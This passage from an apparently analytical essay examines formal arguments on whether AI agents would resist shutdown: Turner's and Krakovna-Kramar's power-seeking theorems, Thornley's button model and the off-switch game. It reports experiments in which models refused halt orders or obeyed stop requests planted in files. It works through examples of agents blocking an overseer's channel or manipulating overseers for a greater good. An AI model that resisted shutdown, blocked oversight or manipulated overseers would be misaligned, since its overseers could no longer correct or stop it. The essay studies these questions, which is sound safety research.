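The example also shows that the result depends on whether the parameter redirects the agent among actions or among outcomes. Suppose the player dies unless the first move is *down*. A learner that can be redirected among the five moves tends to choose one of the other four, and dies. An agent whose reward depends on later outcomes tends to choose *down* and survive. An order to halt could have the same structure. If four of an agent's five commands comply with the order and one evades it, an agent redirected among commands would tend to obey, while one redirected among outcomes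 might tend to refuse. Turner and Tadepalli consider redirection among actions less worrying than redirection among outcomes, but also less useful.

Finally, the argument requires a reward signal. If every reward is zero, permuting the rewards changes nothing, and the agent does whatever the training process produces by default. In Montezuma's Revenge, such an agent usually stays in the first room.

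### Which parameter would change the response to a halt?

Suppose the laboratory trains its agent on a hundred research tasks. In some training runs, an overseer orders the agent to stop renting computing time, and the laboratory rewards it for stopping. By the end of training, the agent obeys the order every time. Whether this agent is retargetable from obeying to refusing depends on which parameter we permute.

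If the laboratory had swapped the rewards for stopping and for carrying on, the same training would presumably have produced an agent that ignores the order. The training process is therefore retargetable with respect to halting. But the laboratory knows which version it ran. The theorem treats the swapped version as another member of the orbit and doesn't give the probability that someone used it by mistake.

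If the agent learned by imitating recorded behaviour, it may have no utility function to permute, only training data to change. Replacing the recordings of people who stop with recordings of people who carry on would change its response to an order to stop, while changing the subject of the research might not.

After training, the operator mainly changes the prompt, which tells the agent what to work on. The agent is retargetable through the prompt only if giving it a different task can make it refuse an order to stop that it would otherwise obey.

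The mathematics allows an agent to be highly retargetable from one task to another but not at all retargetable from stopping to carrying on. Suppose the agent follows the rule "if the overseer has ordered a halt, stop; otherwise do whatever is best for the current task". We can permute the hundred tasks in any way, and the agent will do different work each time but still stop in all hundred cases when the order comes.

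However, a rule that applies only after a halt order arrives doesn't stop the agent from blocking the order. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, stopping halfway is worth 2, and there is an even chance that the overseer will order a halt. If the agent leaves the overseer's channel open, it can expect 6. If it can block the channel at a loss of 1, it can expect 9. An agent that follows the rule but otherwise maximises expected value will block the channel. The rule therefore also has to cover the agent's choices before an order arrives.

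### Must a useful agent be retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli argue that a learning algorithm is useful because people can apply it to many tasks, and that this flexibility suggests retargetability. A training process that could only produce agents that clean rooms would have little value. Turner also writes in his dissertation that useful training processes are often retargetable. If usefulness requires retargetability, and retargetability leads to power-seeking for most parameters, useful agents seem dangerous by default.

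The weak point is that retargetability always relates two particular sets of outcomes. A customer who wants to switch an agent from simulating proteins to simulating galaxies needs it to be retargetable between those two kinds of work. The theorem then implies something about which kind the agent tends to do. To show that the agent tends to refuse an order to stop, we need permutations that turn halting into refusing, and few customers want an agent they can redirect in that way.

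A defender can answer that the two kinds of flexibility are hard to separate in practice. The same training teaches an agent both to finish tasks and how to respond to interruptions, and an agent rewarded for finishing may learn to treat an interruption as another obstacle. This worry is reasonable, but how well training separates the two is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

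In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence by keeping the stop requests the same while changing the work. They took recorded sessions of AI agents doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop at various points, and asked seven models to continue from there. One of the six requests was a notice that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) and must terminate. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator.

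| Model | Failed to comply, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Failed to comply, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| The other four models | 0.6% or less | 1.1% or less |

Four of the seven models responded to a halt in nearly the same way on both benchmarks, which shows that an agent can take on varied tasks without its response to a halt changing much. The other three responded differently on the two benchmarks, though all three still complied in most cases. The benchmarks also used different interfaces, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference. These figures don't test Theorem 3.6, because two sets of software tasks are not an orbit.

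Doubt about the request explains part of the non-compliance. In 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, and most of these responses came from Qwen. When Biyani and colleagues ran a version without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent.

An agent that obeyed every order to halt would avoid such refusals, but anyone could stop it. In a further test without the signature check, the researchers hid a stop request in files and query results that the agents read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always complied with genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 hidden ones, while Qwen stopped for none. The laboratory needs an agent that obeys its overseer specifically, so the agent has to judge who is giving the order. A change of task can affect that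 judgement even if the agent never weighs the value of obeying.

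## Estimating which goals the agent is likely to have

An agent that weighs the value of obeying acts on the goal it actually has, and counting permutations doesn't show which goal that is. When the agent could choose among halting, A and B, halting was optimal in two of the six permutations of its utilities. If training makes it 90 per cent likely that the agent has one of those two goals, and otherwise it has one of the other four, the probability that it refuses to halt is 10 per cent. The theorem is still true, because it compares only how many permutations make halting optimal and how many make refusing optimal.

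The theorem also covers probability distributions over goals, but it doesn't show that refusal is likely under the distribution that training produces. Suppose the two goals that favour halting share the 90 per cent equally, and the other four share the 10 per cent equally. Relabelling the outcomes gives two more distributions, which put 90 per cent on the goals that rank A first and B first respectively. Under either of these, the agent refuses with a probability of 95 per cent. Refusing is therefore more likely than halting in two of the three distributions in the orbit, as the theorem requires, but the laboratory's training produced the one in which halting is more likely.

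Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the count weights all members of an orbit equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

How much the number of ways to refuse matters depends on how training favours halting. In the example, each goal that favours halting is 18 times as likely as each goal that favours refusing. If that ratio stays fixed as the agent gains more ways to refuse, refusal becomes more likely. If training instead fixes the total probability of the goals that favour halting, extra ways to refuse don't change the probability of refusal.

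| Goals favouring refusal for each goal favouring halting | Chance of refusal if each halting goal is 18 times as likely | Chance of refusal if halting goals have 90% in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 33% | 10% |
| 99 | 85% | 10% |

Much of the dispute about the theorems' relevance concerns which of these two assumptions is closer to the way AI systems acquire their goals.

### The objection from motivational inertness

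Thorstad considers an agent in the eight-state environment that assigns the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) to *off*, *start*, the left entrance, L1, L2, the right entrance and the two states of the right-hand room, in that order. This agent shuts down. Swapping the values of *off* and the last state gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), which favours the right-hand room. Swapping the values of *off* and L1 gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), which favours the left.

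The orbit of Thorstad's vector has 1,680 members. If the agent maximises average reward, entering a room is the only optimal choice for 1,210 of them and shutting down is the only optimal choice for 321. The other 149 are ties. The theorem therefore holds for this orbit by a wide margin, yet the agent shuts down, because it maximises its own values and not a permutation of them. Thorstad calls talk about permuted values "motivationally inert", meaning that it is little help in predicting what a given agent will do.

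He thinks the most natural defence of the count treats it as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that favours shutdown could easily have acquired one of the permuted goals if its designers had built or trained it slightly differently. A laboratory that trains many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown. But Turner and colleagues' model doesn't represent learning, so it can't show that the agent could easily have acquired those goals.

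Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. It is conceivable that different parents, genes and upbringing would have swapped these values, but he doesn't think this could easily have happened. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Learning that he could also blackmail or murder the lady doesn't make him much more likely to harm her. In terms of the table, his upbringing fixed the total probability of criminal goals, regardless of how many crimes are available.

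The comparison is most persuasive when refusing would do obvious harm. Thorstad considers a superintelligent agent choosing between shutting down and disempowering humanity, and he argues that even a moderate capacity for moral learning would lead it to shut down. The choice is less obvious for the agent renting computing time, because more simulations may be useful and harmless. It must also have learned that an overseer's order outweighs a good use of the money, and an agent could have decent values without having learned this.

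### How hard is it to specify a harmless goal?

Turner and colleagues reply that harmless reward functions may be hard to specify, and Turner's argument about complexity gives this some support. Suppose simpler reward functions are more likely, so that each extra bit in the shortest program that computes a reward function halves its probability. The shortest program for a reward function that favours shutdown can be made to favour staying active by adding an instruction that swaps the rewards of two states. If this adds 10 bits, the new reward function is at least 1/1,024 as likely as the original.

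So reward functions that favour staying active can't be extremely unlikely just because they are complex. But a lower bound of about 0.1 per cent is compatible with an agent that almost always obeys. Turner expects the true figure to be much higher, since many different swaps would work. The argument also assumes that the process that selects the goal is more likely to select short programs, which may not be true of neural network training.

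*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Joar Skalse and colleagues about proxies, which are reward functions that stand in for what the designers want. A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward function. If the agent can follow any policy, including one that makes random choices, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward function ranks all policies equally. If the set of policies is suitably restricted, for instance to deterministic ones, a proxy can be unhackable even when neither function ranks all policies equally.

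This supports the claim that a useful reward function will usually differ somewhere from what the designers want, but it doesn't show that the difference concerns halting. For example, a laboratory's proxy might overvalue long reports and still rank every obedient policy above every disobedient one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical faulty proxy, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct but didn't make the answers correct more often.

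Thorstad doubts that designers will have to reduce their wishes to a crude formula. He told GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand the unstated parts of an instruction, but a short conversation can't establish whether that understanding controls its actions during a long task.

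### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* considers only training-compatible goals, those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Krakovna and Kramar, researchers at DeepMind, assume that the agent learns a goal, meaning an internal representation of the outcomes it favours and disfavours. For simplicity, they treat this goal as a reward function, though it needn't be the one the designers used.

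The video game CoinRun is an example of how several goals can fit the same training. The agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training, so a goal that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end both fit. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

The new situation in their theorem is a state that the agent never visited in training. One action there always leads to a terminal state, *off*, and the other actions lead elsewhere. Every state the agent can reach from there is also new to it. Krakovna and Kramar argue that, because the agent collected no rewards in these states during training, a training-compatible goal stays training-compatible when their rewards are permuted.

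They then look for states that can take over the reward of *off*. A recurrent state is one to which the agent can keep returning. Let V be the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted:

V = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ P(the agent is in the state at step t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Let r be the reward of *off* and x the reward of the recurrent state. In this model, *off* pays only once, on the first step. Suppose V is greater than 1 and shutting down is strictly best. The proof swaps the two rewards:

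1. Shutting down is worth r, and visiting the recurrent state is worth at least Vx. Since shutting down is best, r > Vx, and therefore r > x.
2. After the swap, shutting down is worth x, and visiting the recurrent state is worth at least Vr.
3. Since V > 1 and r > x, Vr > x. Shutting down is no longer optimal.

If n recurrent states have V greater than 1, each goal that favours shutdown yields n permuted goals that favour avoiding it. No two of these permuted goals are the same, because each swap gives the high reward to a different state. Theorem 3.6 on retargetable decision rules then implies that, among goals that favour either shutdown or avoiding it, at least n/(n + 1) favour avoiding it.

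A recurrent state counts only if the agent is patient enough. If it takes d steps to get there and the agent can then stay, V is γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). For a state ten steps away, this exceeds 1 when

γ⁹ > 1 − γ,

which requires γ to be above about 0.82.

| Steps to a state where the agent can stay | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

With nine such states ten steps away and γ = 0.9, at least 90 per cent of the goals counted would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If the agent is more patient (a higher γ), more states meet the condition, so the guaranteed share rises. Treating this share as a probability requires a further assumption about how likely training is to produce each of the training-compatible goals.

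### The six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions that they would like future work to relax or examine:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible ones, all of which are equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient, meaning that γ is high.
- The agent can't reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation.

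The swap fails when rewards are negative because repeated visits to a state add up its losses. Suppose *off* gives a reward of −2 once, a neighbouring state gives −1 at every step, and γ is 0.9. Shutting down then totals −2 and staying in the neighbouring state totals −10. After the swap, shutting down totals −1 and staying totals −20. The agent, which gets a negative reward whatever it does, prefers shutdown both before and after the swap.

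The condition about unfamiliar states excludes many ordinary halt instructions. If the laboratory's agent refuses an unusual order and goes back to running simulations, it returns to states it knows from training. Its behaviour in those states limits which rewards they can have, so we can't freely swap their rewards with that of *off*.

The claim that permuting unseen rewards never makes a goal incompatible with training assumes that the agent could not have reached the unseen states during training. Suppose instead that it obeyed a hundred halt instructions, but could have refused each time and entered states it never visited. Its obedience then rules out goals that put a very large reward on those states, because refusing would have been optimal under those goals. However, the definition of compatibility assumes that the agent behaved optimally, and a real agent may have obeyed only because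 it never discovered what it could do by refusing.

### A shutdown that pays only once

The proof depends on the single payment for *off*. The swap can fail if *off* pays at every step, as in the 2021 model.

Suppose the agent can shut down or walk ten steps to a room where it can stay. It gets no reward on the way, and γ is 0.9. The table below gives the total rewards, measured from the first step after the choice.

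| How *off* pays | *Off* has reward 2, room has 1 | After the swap: *off* has reward 1, room has 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Shut down: 2; go to room: 3.87 | Shut down: 1; go to room: 7.75 |
| At every step | Shut down: 20; go to room: 3.87 | Shut down: 10; go to room: 7.75 |

If *off* gives a reward only once, the agent avoids shutdown both before and after the swap. If *off* gives a reward at every step, the agent shuts down both times, because it can start collecting rewards in *off* nine steps earlier than in the room.

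The swap works for more reward functions when the agent is more patient, but no γ below 1 makes it work for all of them. With repeated payments, the swap produces a goal that avoids shutdown only if γ⁹ times the original reward of *off* exceeds that of the room. At γ = 0.99, γ⁹ is about 0.91, so the swap works if the rewards of *off* and the room are 2 and 1, but not if they are 1.05 and 1. The delay is irrelevant for every pair of rewards only when the agent maximises average reward, which is the case the 2021 shutdown theorem covers.

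Whether *off* gives its reward once or at every step also affects how extreme the result is. Suppose the agent can reach nine other states in one step and stay in any of them, and all ten rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If *off* gives its reward at every step, shutdown is optimal for a tenth of goals. If it gives its reward only once and γ is 0.9, that reward must be more than ten times the highest of the other nine, which happens for one goal in ten billion. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is then far above the guaranteed "at least 90 per cent", but only because the model assigns no value to a halted agent's remaining future.

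The appropriate version depends on the agent's goal. If the agent cares about rewards that it receives only while running, a single reward makes sense. If it cares about the condition of the world, that condition usually persists after the agent halts. For example, an agent that wants the laboratory's budget to remain unspent gets what it wants every day that it is off. Neither version describes an order to stop buying computing time, because the agent can continue its work under that order.

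### Are compatible goals equally likely?

Thorstad mainly criticizes the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. He notes that it needs more detail if there are infinitely many possible reward functions. One could supply that detail by limiting the size of the rewards and allowing only finitely many values. The n/(n + 1) result also holds under a weaker assumption, that swapping the rewards of two unseen states never changes a goal's probability. Goals with large rewards could then be rarer than goals with small ones, as long as *off* is just as likely as any other unseen state to have a given reward.

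To show why even this is implausible, Thorstad imagines that you come across an unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. If your goal in this new situation were equally likely to be any permutation of these values, the probability that you would walk away would be at most a half, and it would fall with each additional way to misbehave. But you know what theft is and that it is wrong, and you can easily apply this to an unfamiliar snake.

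He argues that current AI systems learn in a similar way. They represent features that many situations share, such as theft, danger and black-market sales, and use these features to respond to new cases. He cites research on the concepts that language models represent internally and on their ability to handle new tasks from a few examples or instructions. They don't perform perfectly in unfamiliar situations, but a model that won't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

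The laboratory's agent may likewise recognise a new halt instruction as similar to earlier ones. It might have obeyed a hundred orders to stop renting computers before receiving its first order to stop buying electricity. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that it applies the old lesson and obeys, and that otherwise its goal is a random draw of the kind Krakovna and Kramar assume, with nine suitable recurrent states. The probability of refusal is then between 4.5 and 5 per cent, and adding a thousand more states could not raise it above 5 per cent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the agent is to apply the old lesson to the new order.

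Thorstad expects an AI to be more likely to comply with an urgent order backed by good reasons than with an unexplained announcement in the middle of a task. He also accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that adding more could make systems safer. But the theorem gives no evidence that current training lacks such requests.

### When the wrong lesson carries over

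The same ability to generalise can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend, even though they rewarded the right behaviour in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. When they moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway.

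This experiment supports Krakovna and Kramar's claim that behaviour in training may fit several goals, and that the agent can acquire one nobody wanted. But it is also evidence that the goals that fit the training are not equally likely. Many reward functions fit it, including ones that reward jumping on the spot in any level where the coin has moved. The agent kept heading for the end of the level, which had always accompanied success, rather than doing something so arbitrary.

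Thorstad describes two similar cases. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and in levels with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent learned to chop trees quickly where trees were plentiful, then deforested new environments. Both agents overvalued a resource that had been useful in training. This kind of error is more relevant to a halt on resource use than a random permutation would be. An agent trained on tasks where more computing time always improved results might come to value computing time for its own sake.

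*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why good behaviour in training is limited evidence about such goals. It considers an agent that learns to label computer code. Even if every training label is correct, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different labels when someone writes code designed to fool the engineer.

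Suppose one possible goal for the laboratory's agent is to obey the overseer and another is to obey messages that arrive through the usual control channel. If the first is initially four times as likely as the second, it is still four times as likely after the agent obeys a hundred of the overseer's orders sent through that channel, because an agent with either goal would obey them all. The agent's response to a single order sent by another route would be more informative than its responses to another hundred sent through the usual channel.

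Including a few such orders in training may not be enough. If they make up 1 per cent of the training runs, an agent that obeys only the usual channel still earns full reward in the other 99 per cent, so there is little pressure to learn the distinction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a remedy in which an adversary keeps changing the mix of training situations to make the agent's expected regret as large as possible. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent could have earned and what it did earn. An agent that keeps failing on the unusual orders therefore sees more of them.

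The paper reports that this method helps mitigate goal misgeneralisation. Choosing situations by highest regret has an advantage over choosing them by lowest reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 in a situation where the maximum is 1, and 4 in another where the maximum is 10. The first has the lower reward, but the agent has nothing left to learn there. The second has a regret of 6, so the adversary selects it. The method can find a mistaken goal only if the adversary can produce a situation in which the mistake matters.

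Language models also provide evidence against treating goals as separate rewards for separate states. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews research on emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow subject makes a language model misaligned across many others. The training data that produced this effect included harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward). If a model learned an independent reward for each unseen state, training on aesthetic preferences would not systematically change its behavior on other subjects.

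This supports Thorstad's claim that learned dispositions extend well beyond the training examples, but it weakens his optimism about the behaviour they produce. A laboratory could train its agent to obey halt instructions, then unintentionally change how it responds to them by retraining it on an unrelated subject. Thorstad also observes that many examples of misgeneralisation come from very simple systems, but emergent misalignment occurs in language models, which aren't simple. He is more convincing when he says that no known example approaches the degree of misalignment needed for a catastrophe, but refusing to stop renting computers requires much less.

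*The Veto Variable* argues that goal misgeneralisation can turn even a benign intended goal, such as human welfare, into one that gives the agent an incentive to resist human override. This is one way an agent could come to refuse a halt, and the experiments show that the first step, learning an unintended goal, does occur. Finding out how often the learned goal favours refusal requires measuring it in the system in question, because neither the number of compatible reward functions nor a list of past failures gives that frequency.

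### Turner's reassessment

Turner later objected to how his own work used reward functions. He wrote in 2023 that reward functions are not goals and that real-world policies are not optimal. In reinforcement learning, reward usually serves mainly to determine how the training algorithm updates the network, and it doesn't have to become something the agent wants. If the laboratory rewards its agent for stopping, the update strengthens whatever inside the network contributed to stopping, which might be respect for the overseer or a habit of finishing quickly after receiving a message.

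In an online discussion of Turner's early results, another researcher had already raised the related objection that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. By the researcher's analogy, the arrangement of neurons that would maximise a person's reproductive success might include vast knowledge from birth, but we learn nothing about how people behave by studying it. Turner replied at the time that a simplified model is a reasonable starting point if one then examines which differences from reality matter. He also argued that an agent needn't be perfect to notice that most goals are easier to achieve if it isn't shut down.

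He later added that the critic had been right that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided", and that ignoring this had made his work much less useful. Replacing optimal policies with retargetable decision rules addresses part of the objection, because the agent no longer has to choose perfectly. Krakovna and Kramar address another part by allowing the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but they still have to assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal works like a reward function.

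Turner still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that choose based on outcomes they care about, such as how many diamonds a plan will produce. The theorems could apply to a utility function inside a trained system, if the system uses one to compare plans in terms of its own concepts. We would then permute the importance the system gives to the things it represents, rather than the rewards assigned to physical states of the world.

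Suppose the laboratory's agent judges plans by two features, research results with weight a and obedience to its overseer with weight b. It can obey, which gives no further results, or refuse and carry on in any of nine data centres. The best of these gives one unit of results, and obeying gives one unit of obedience. The agent obeys if b is greater than a. If the weights are 3 and 1, swapping them changes its choice, so obeying is optimal under one permutation and refusing under the other. The result is the same with 900 data centres. A count over physical states would have favoured refusal by at least nine to one, but the agent judges plans by only two features, so there is only one relevant swap.

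A system with many concepts could again have more permutations that favour refusing. Checking this would require evidence about which concepts it uses to plan and how much weight it gives them. Without that evidence, the mathematics doesn't imply that the laboratory's agent wants more computing time.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner writes that there is no good evidence or argument that future language models will pose an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. But he worries about people turning such models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. The laboratory has done this with its year of simulations. Even if training left the agent with no desire for computing time, its instructions give it a reason to want some, and its response to the overseer's order depends on how it reconciles the order with those instructions.

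## Taking the halt instruction itself into account

In the models of Turner and colleagues, the agent can enter a halted state, but nobody orders it to, so it can't learn anything from an order or value obeying one. Adding an overseer who gives the order may strengthen the case for refusal or eliminate it.

### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the overseer a shutdown button. Before the overseer decides whether to press it, the agent can do one of three things:

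- *Leave* the button alone, so that the overseer presses it with probability g.
- *Prevent* a press, which lowers the probability to f.
- *Cause* a press, which raises the probability to h.

A press shuts the agent down at once, so the agent can refuse only by interfering beforehand. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 10 to running and 4 to being halted:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
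|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 7 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 |

This agent prevents the press. If we exchange the two values, causing the press is worth 9.4 and the agent does that instead.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise expected value. In it, a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each, and the agent's preferences and choices have to meet six conditions:

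1. *Option Set Independence.* Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. *Backward Induction.* It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to judge its present actions.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* It doesn't care whether it interfered with the button, only about what else happens.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it.
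5. *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. *Better Chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.

Thornley proves that such an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and reliably causes the press if that preference is reversed. Under the third and fourth conditions, the agent's choice of action doesn't affect how good it considers a shutdown or continued running. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make a press, and Better Chances determines which one the agent chooses.

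The proof doesn't count goals, so the objections to treating permutations as probabilities don't apply to it. But it takes the agent's preference as given. It also assumes that interfering has no downside for the agent, so the prediction is the same if being halted is worth 9.9 instead of 4, although the agent then gains only 0.04 by preventing the press. The argument still applies if a press freezes the agent's account with the computing provider instead of ending the agent's existence, as long as the agent prefers an open account.

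Thornley's other two theorems concern how often an agent has such a preference and what it will give up to act on it. Suppose an agent's task is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in both short and long runs. With 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either ranks any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. The remaining theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence whether the button is pressed. Take an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that doesn't mind an extra step without discoveries. It will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101, and a more patient agent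 will give up more. Whether the agent interferes depends on whether people can make interfering require a larger sacrifice than it is willing to make.

### The order as evidence

An agent can learn something from an order to stop. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model around this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether its plan is good. It can carry out the plan without allowing any interference, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the plan's value as a random quantity U that the human knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth

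E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than either 0 or E[U], the value of acting immediately.

Suppose the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 6 because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore accepts the off switch because doing so serves its own goal.

We can add the same reasoning to the example with the button. Continuing is still worth 10 if all goes well, and halting is still worth 4, but now there is a risk r that continuing leads to an outcome worth −100. Continuing is then worth

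10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r,

which is less than 4 once r exceeds about 5.5 per cent. If the agent initially puts the risk at 1 per cent, continuing is worth 8.9. If the order raises its estimate to 20 per cent, continuing is worth −12, and obeying is better.

Thorstad applies this idea to Thornley's model by letting a human request shutdown before the agent chooses what to do about the button. Thornley's six conditions can all still hold. At a risk of 20 per cent, preventing the press is worth −10.4, leaving the button alone is worth −4, and causing the press is worth 2.4. The theorem now implies that the agent will shut itself down, because the request has reversed the preference assumed in the theorem.

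How much a halt order raises the agent's estimate of the risk depends on how much likelier the overseer is to give one when there is danger than when there isn't. To raise the estimate from 1 to 20 per cent, the order must be about 25 times as likely when there is danger, as it would be if the overseer ordered a halt in 75 per cent of dangerous cases and 3 per cent of safe ones. To reach the threshold of 5.5 per cent, the ratio has to be about 5.7. The ratio for an order to stop renting computing time is often lower than that. If the laboratory freezes spending in half of the months in which nothing is wrong, the order raises the estimate to about 2 per cent at most, even if the overseer never misses a danger. Continuing is still the better choice at that level of risk, so the agent needs some other reason to obey a routine budget order.

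The quality of the overseer's judgement also affects whether the agent wants to keep the channel open before any order arrives. Blocking the channel leaves the agent with an expected value of 8.9. The following table gives the value of leaving it open if the overseer catches 75 per cent of dangers:

| Orders to halt in safe cases | Agent can ignore the order | Order takes effect automatically |
|---|---|---|
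| 3% | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| 30% | 8.90 | 7.90 |

The agent would give up as much as 0.60 to keep the channel open when false alarms are rare, but when they are common, it would ignore the orders if it could and block a button it couldn't ignore. In this example, the agent leaves an automatic button alone only if false alarms occur in fewer than about 13 per cent of safe cases.

### When the agent has no reason to defer

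The off-switch game therefore depends on the human being a good enough judge and on the agent being unsure. A small extension shows how the two are related. Let p be the agent's probability that its plan is worth 10 and not −10, and let e be the probability that the human decides wrongly in either case. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so the agent prefers waiting to acting only if

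e < 1 − p.

An agent that is 60 per cent confident in its plan will wait for a human who is wrong up to 40 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence the limit is 5 per cent, and an agent that is certain won't wait for a human who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that the robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

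The overseer and the agent may also have different information. The overseer may see only the bill for computing time, while the agent sees how close the simulations are to an important result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the two choose the best policies for their shared payoff, giving either of them more information can make the agent wait more often or less often.

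An uncertain agent can also start from the wrong beliefs. In the example with a possible outcome of −100, suppose the overseer is again 25 times as likely to order a halt when there is danger. An agent that initially puts the risk below about 0.23 per cent still expects to do better by continuing after the order. If it puts the risk at exactly zero, no order can raise it. The agent may also be wrong about how bad the outcome would be for people. If it accepts that the risk is 20 per cent but values the outcome at −5 instead of −100, continuing is worth 7 and it refuses. It would obey only if it valued the outcome below −20. Further orders don't correct that mistake if the agent treats them only as evidence of how likely the outcome is.

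In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark considers an agent that is certain of its goal and trusts its ability to achieve it. Such an agent sees no corrective value in human oversight, only a chance that someone will stop it. Clark argues that it has an incentive to weaken the oversight even if its goal is human welfare, because it can do so without harming the people it wants to help. Even if it does harm the overseers, they are a small part of the population. Suppose the agent's goal covers five million people, and manipulating five overseers would reduce each overseer's welfare by 1 unit. If this lets the agent finish a project that benefits everyone by 0.001 units, the gain is 5,000 units and the loss is 5. Clark accepts that an agent that is uncertain about its goal would prefer to defer to humans, provided its beliefs are well calibrated and the humans are rational enough.

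Thorstad acknowledges that the off-switch argument has critics and cites Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025). He replies to such objections by asking for evidence that agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, even after people have told them emphatically. This reply is reasonable for an urgent warning of catastrophe, but weaker for an unexplained budget order, since an agent needn't be badly confused to think that the overseer has underestimated the value of a few more simulations.

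### Preferences about disobedience

An agent might obey an order to halt even if it learns nothing from the order about the risks of continuing. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but given that its owner has told it to drop it, it prefers to do so. Thorstad calls the second preference conditional and thinks an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would have similar preferences about orders to shut down.

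Such an agent violates Thornley's third condition, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. When a human asks for a shutdown, the agent distinguishes a history in which it prevents the shutdown from one in which it complies, even if everything else is the same. We can represent this as a penalty d for interfering after an order. In the first table, preventing the press is then worth 9.4 − d and leaving the button alone is still worth 7, so the agent leaves it alone if d is greater than 2.4. If the agent could ignore the order, it would compare 10 − d for ignoring it with 4 for complying, so d would have to be greater than 6 for it to comply.

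This penalty, like a rule of stopping when ordered, doesn't keep the agent from blocking the channel before an order is sent, unless the agent also respects wishes it can foresee the overseer having.

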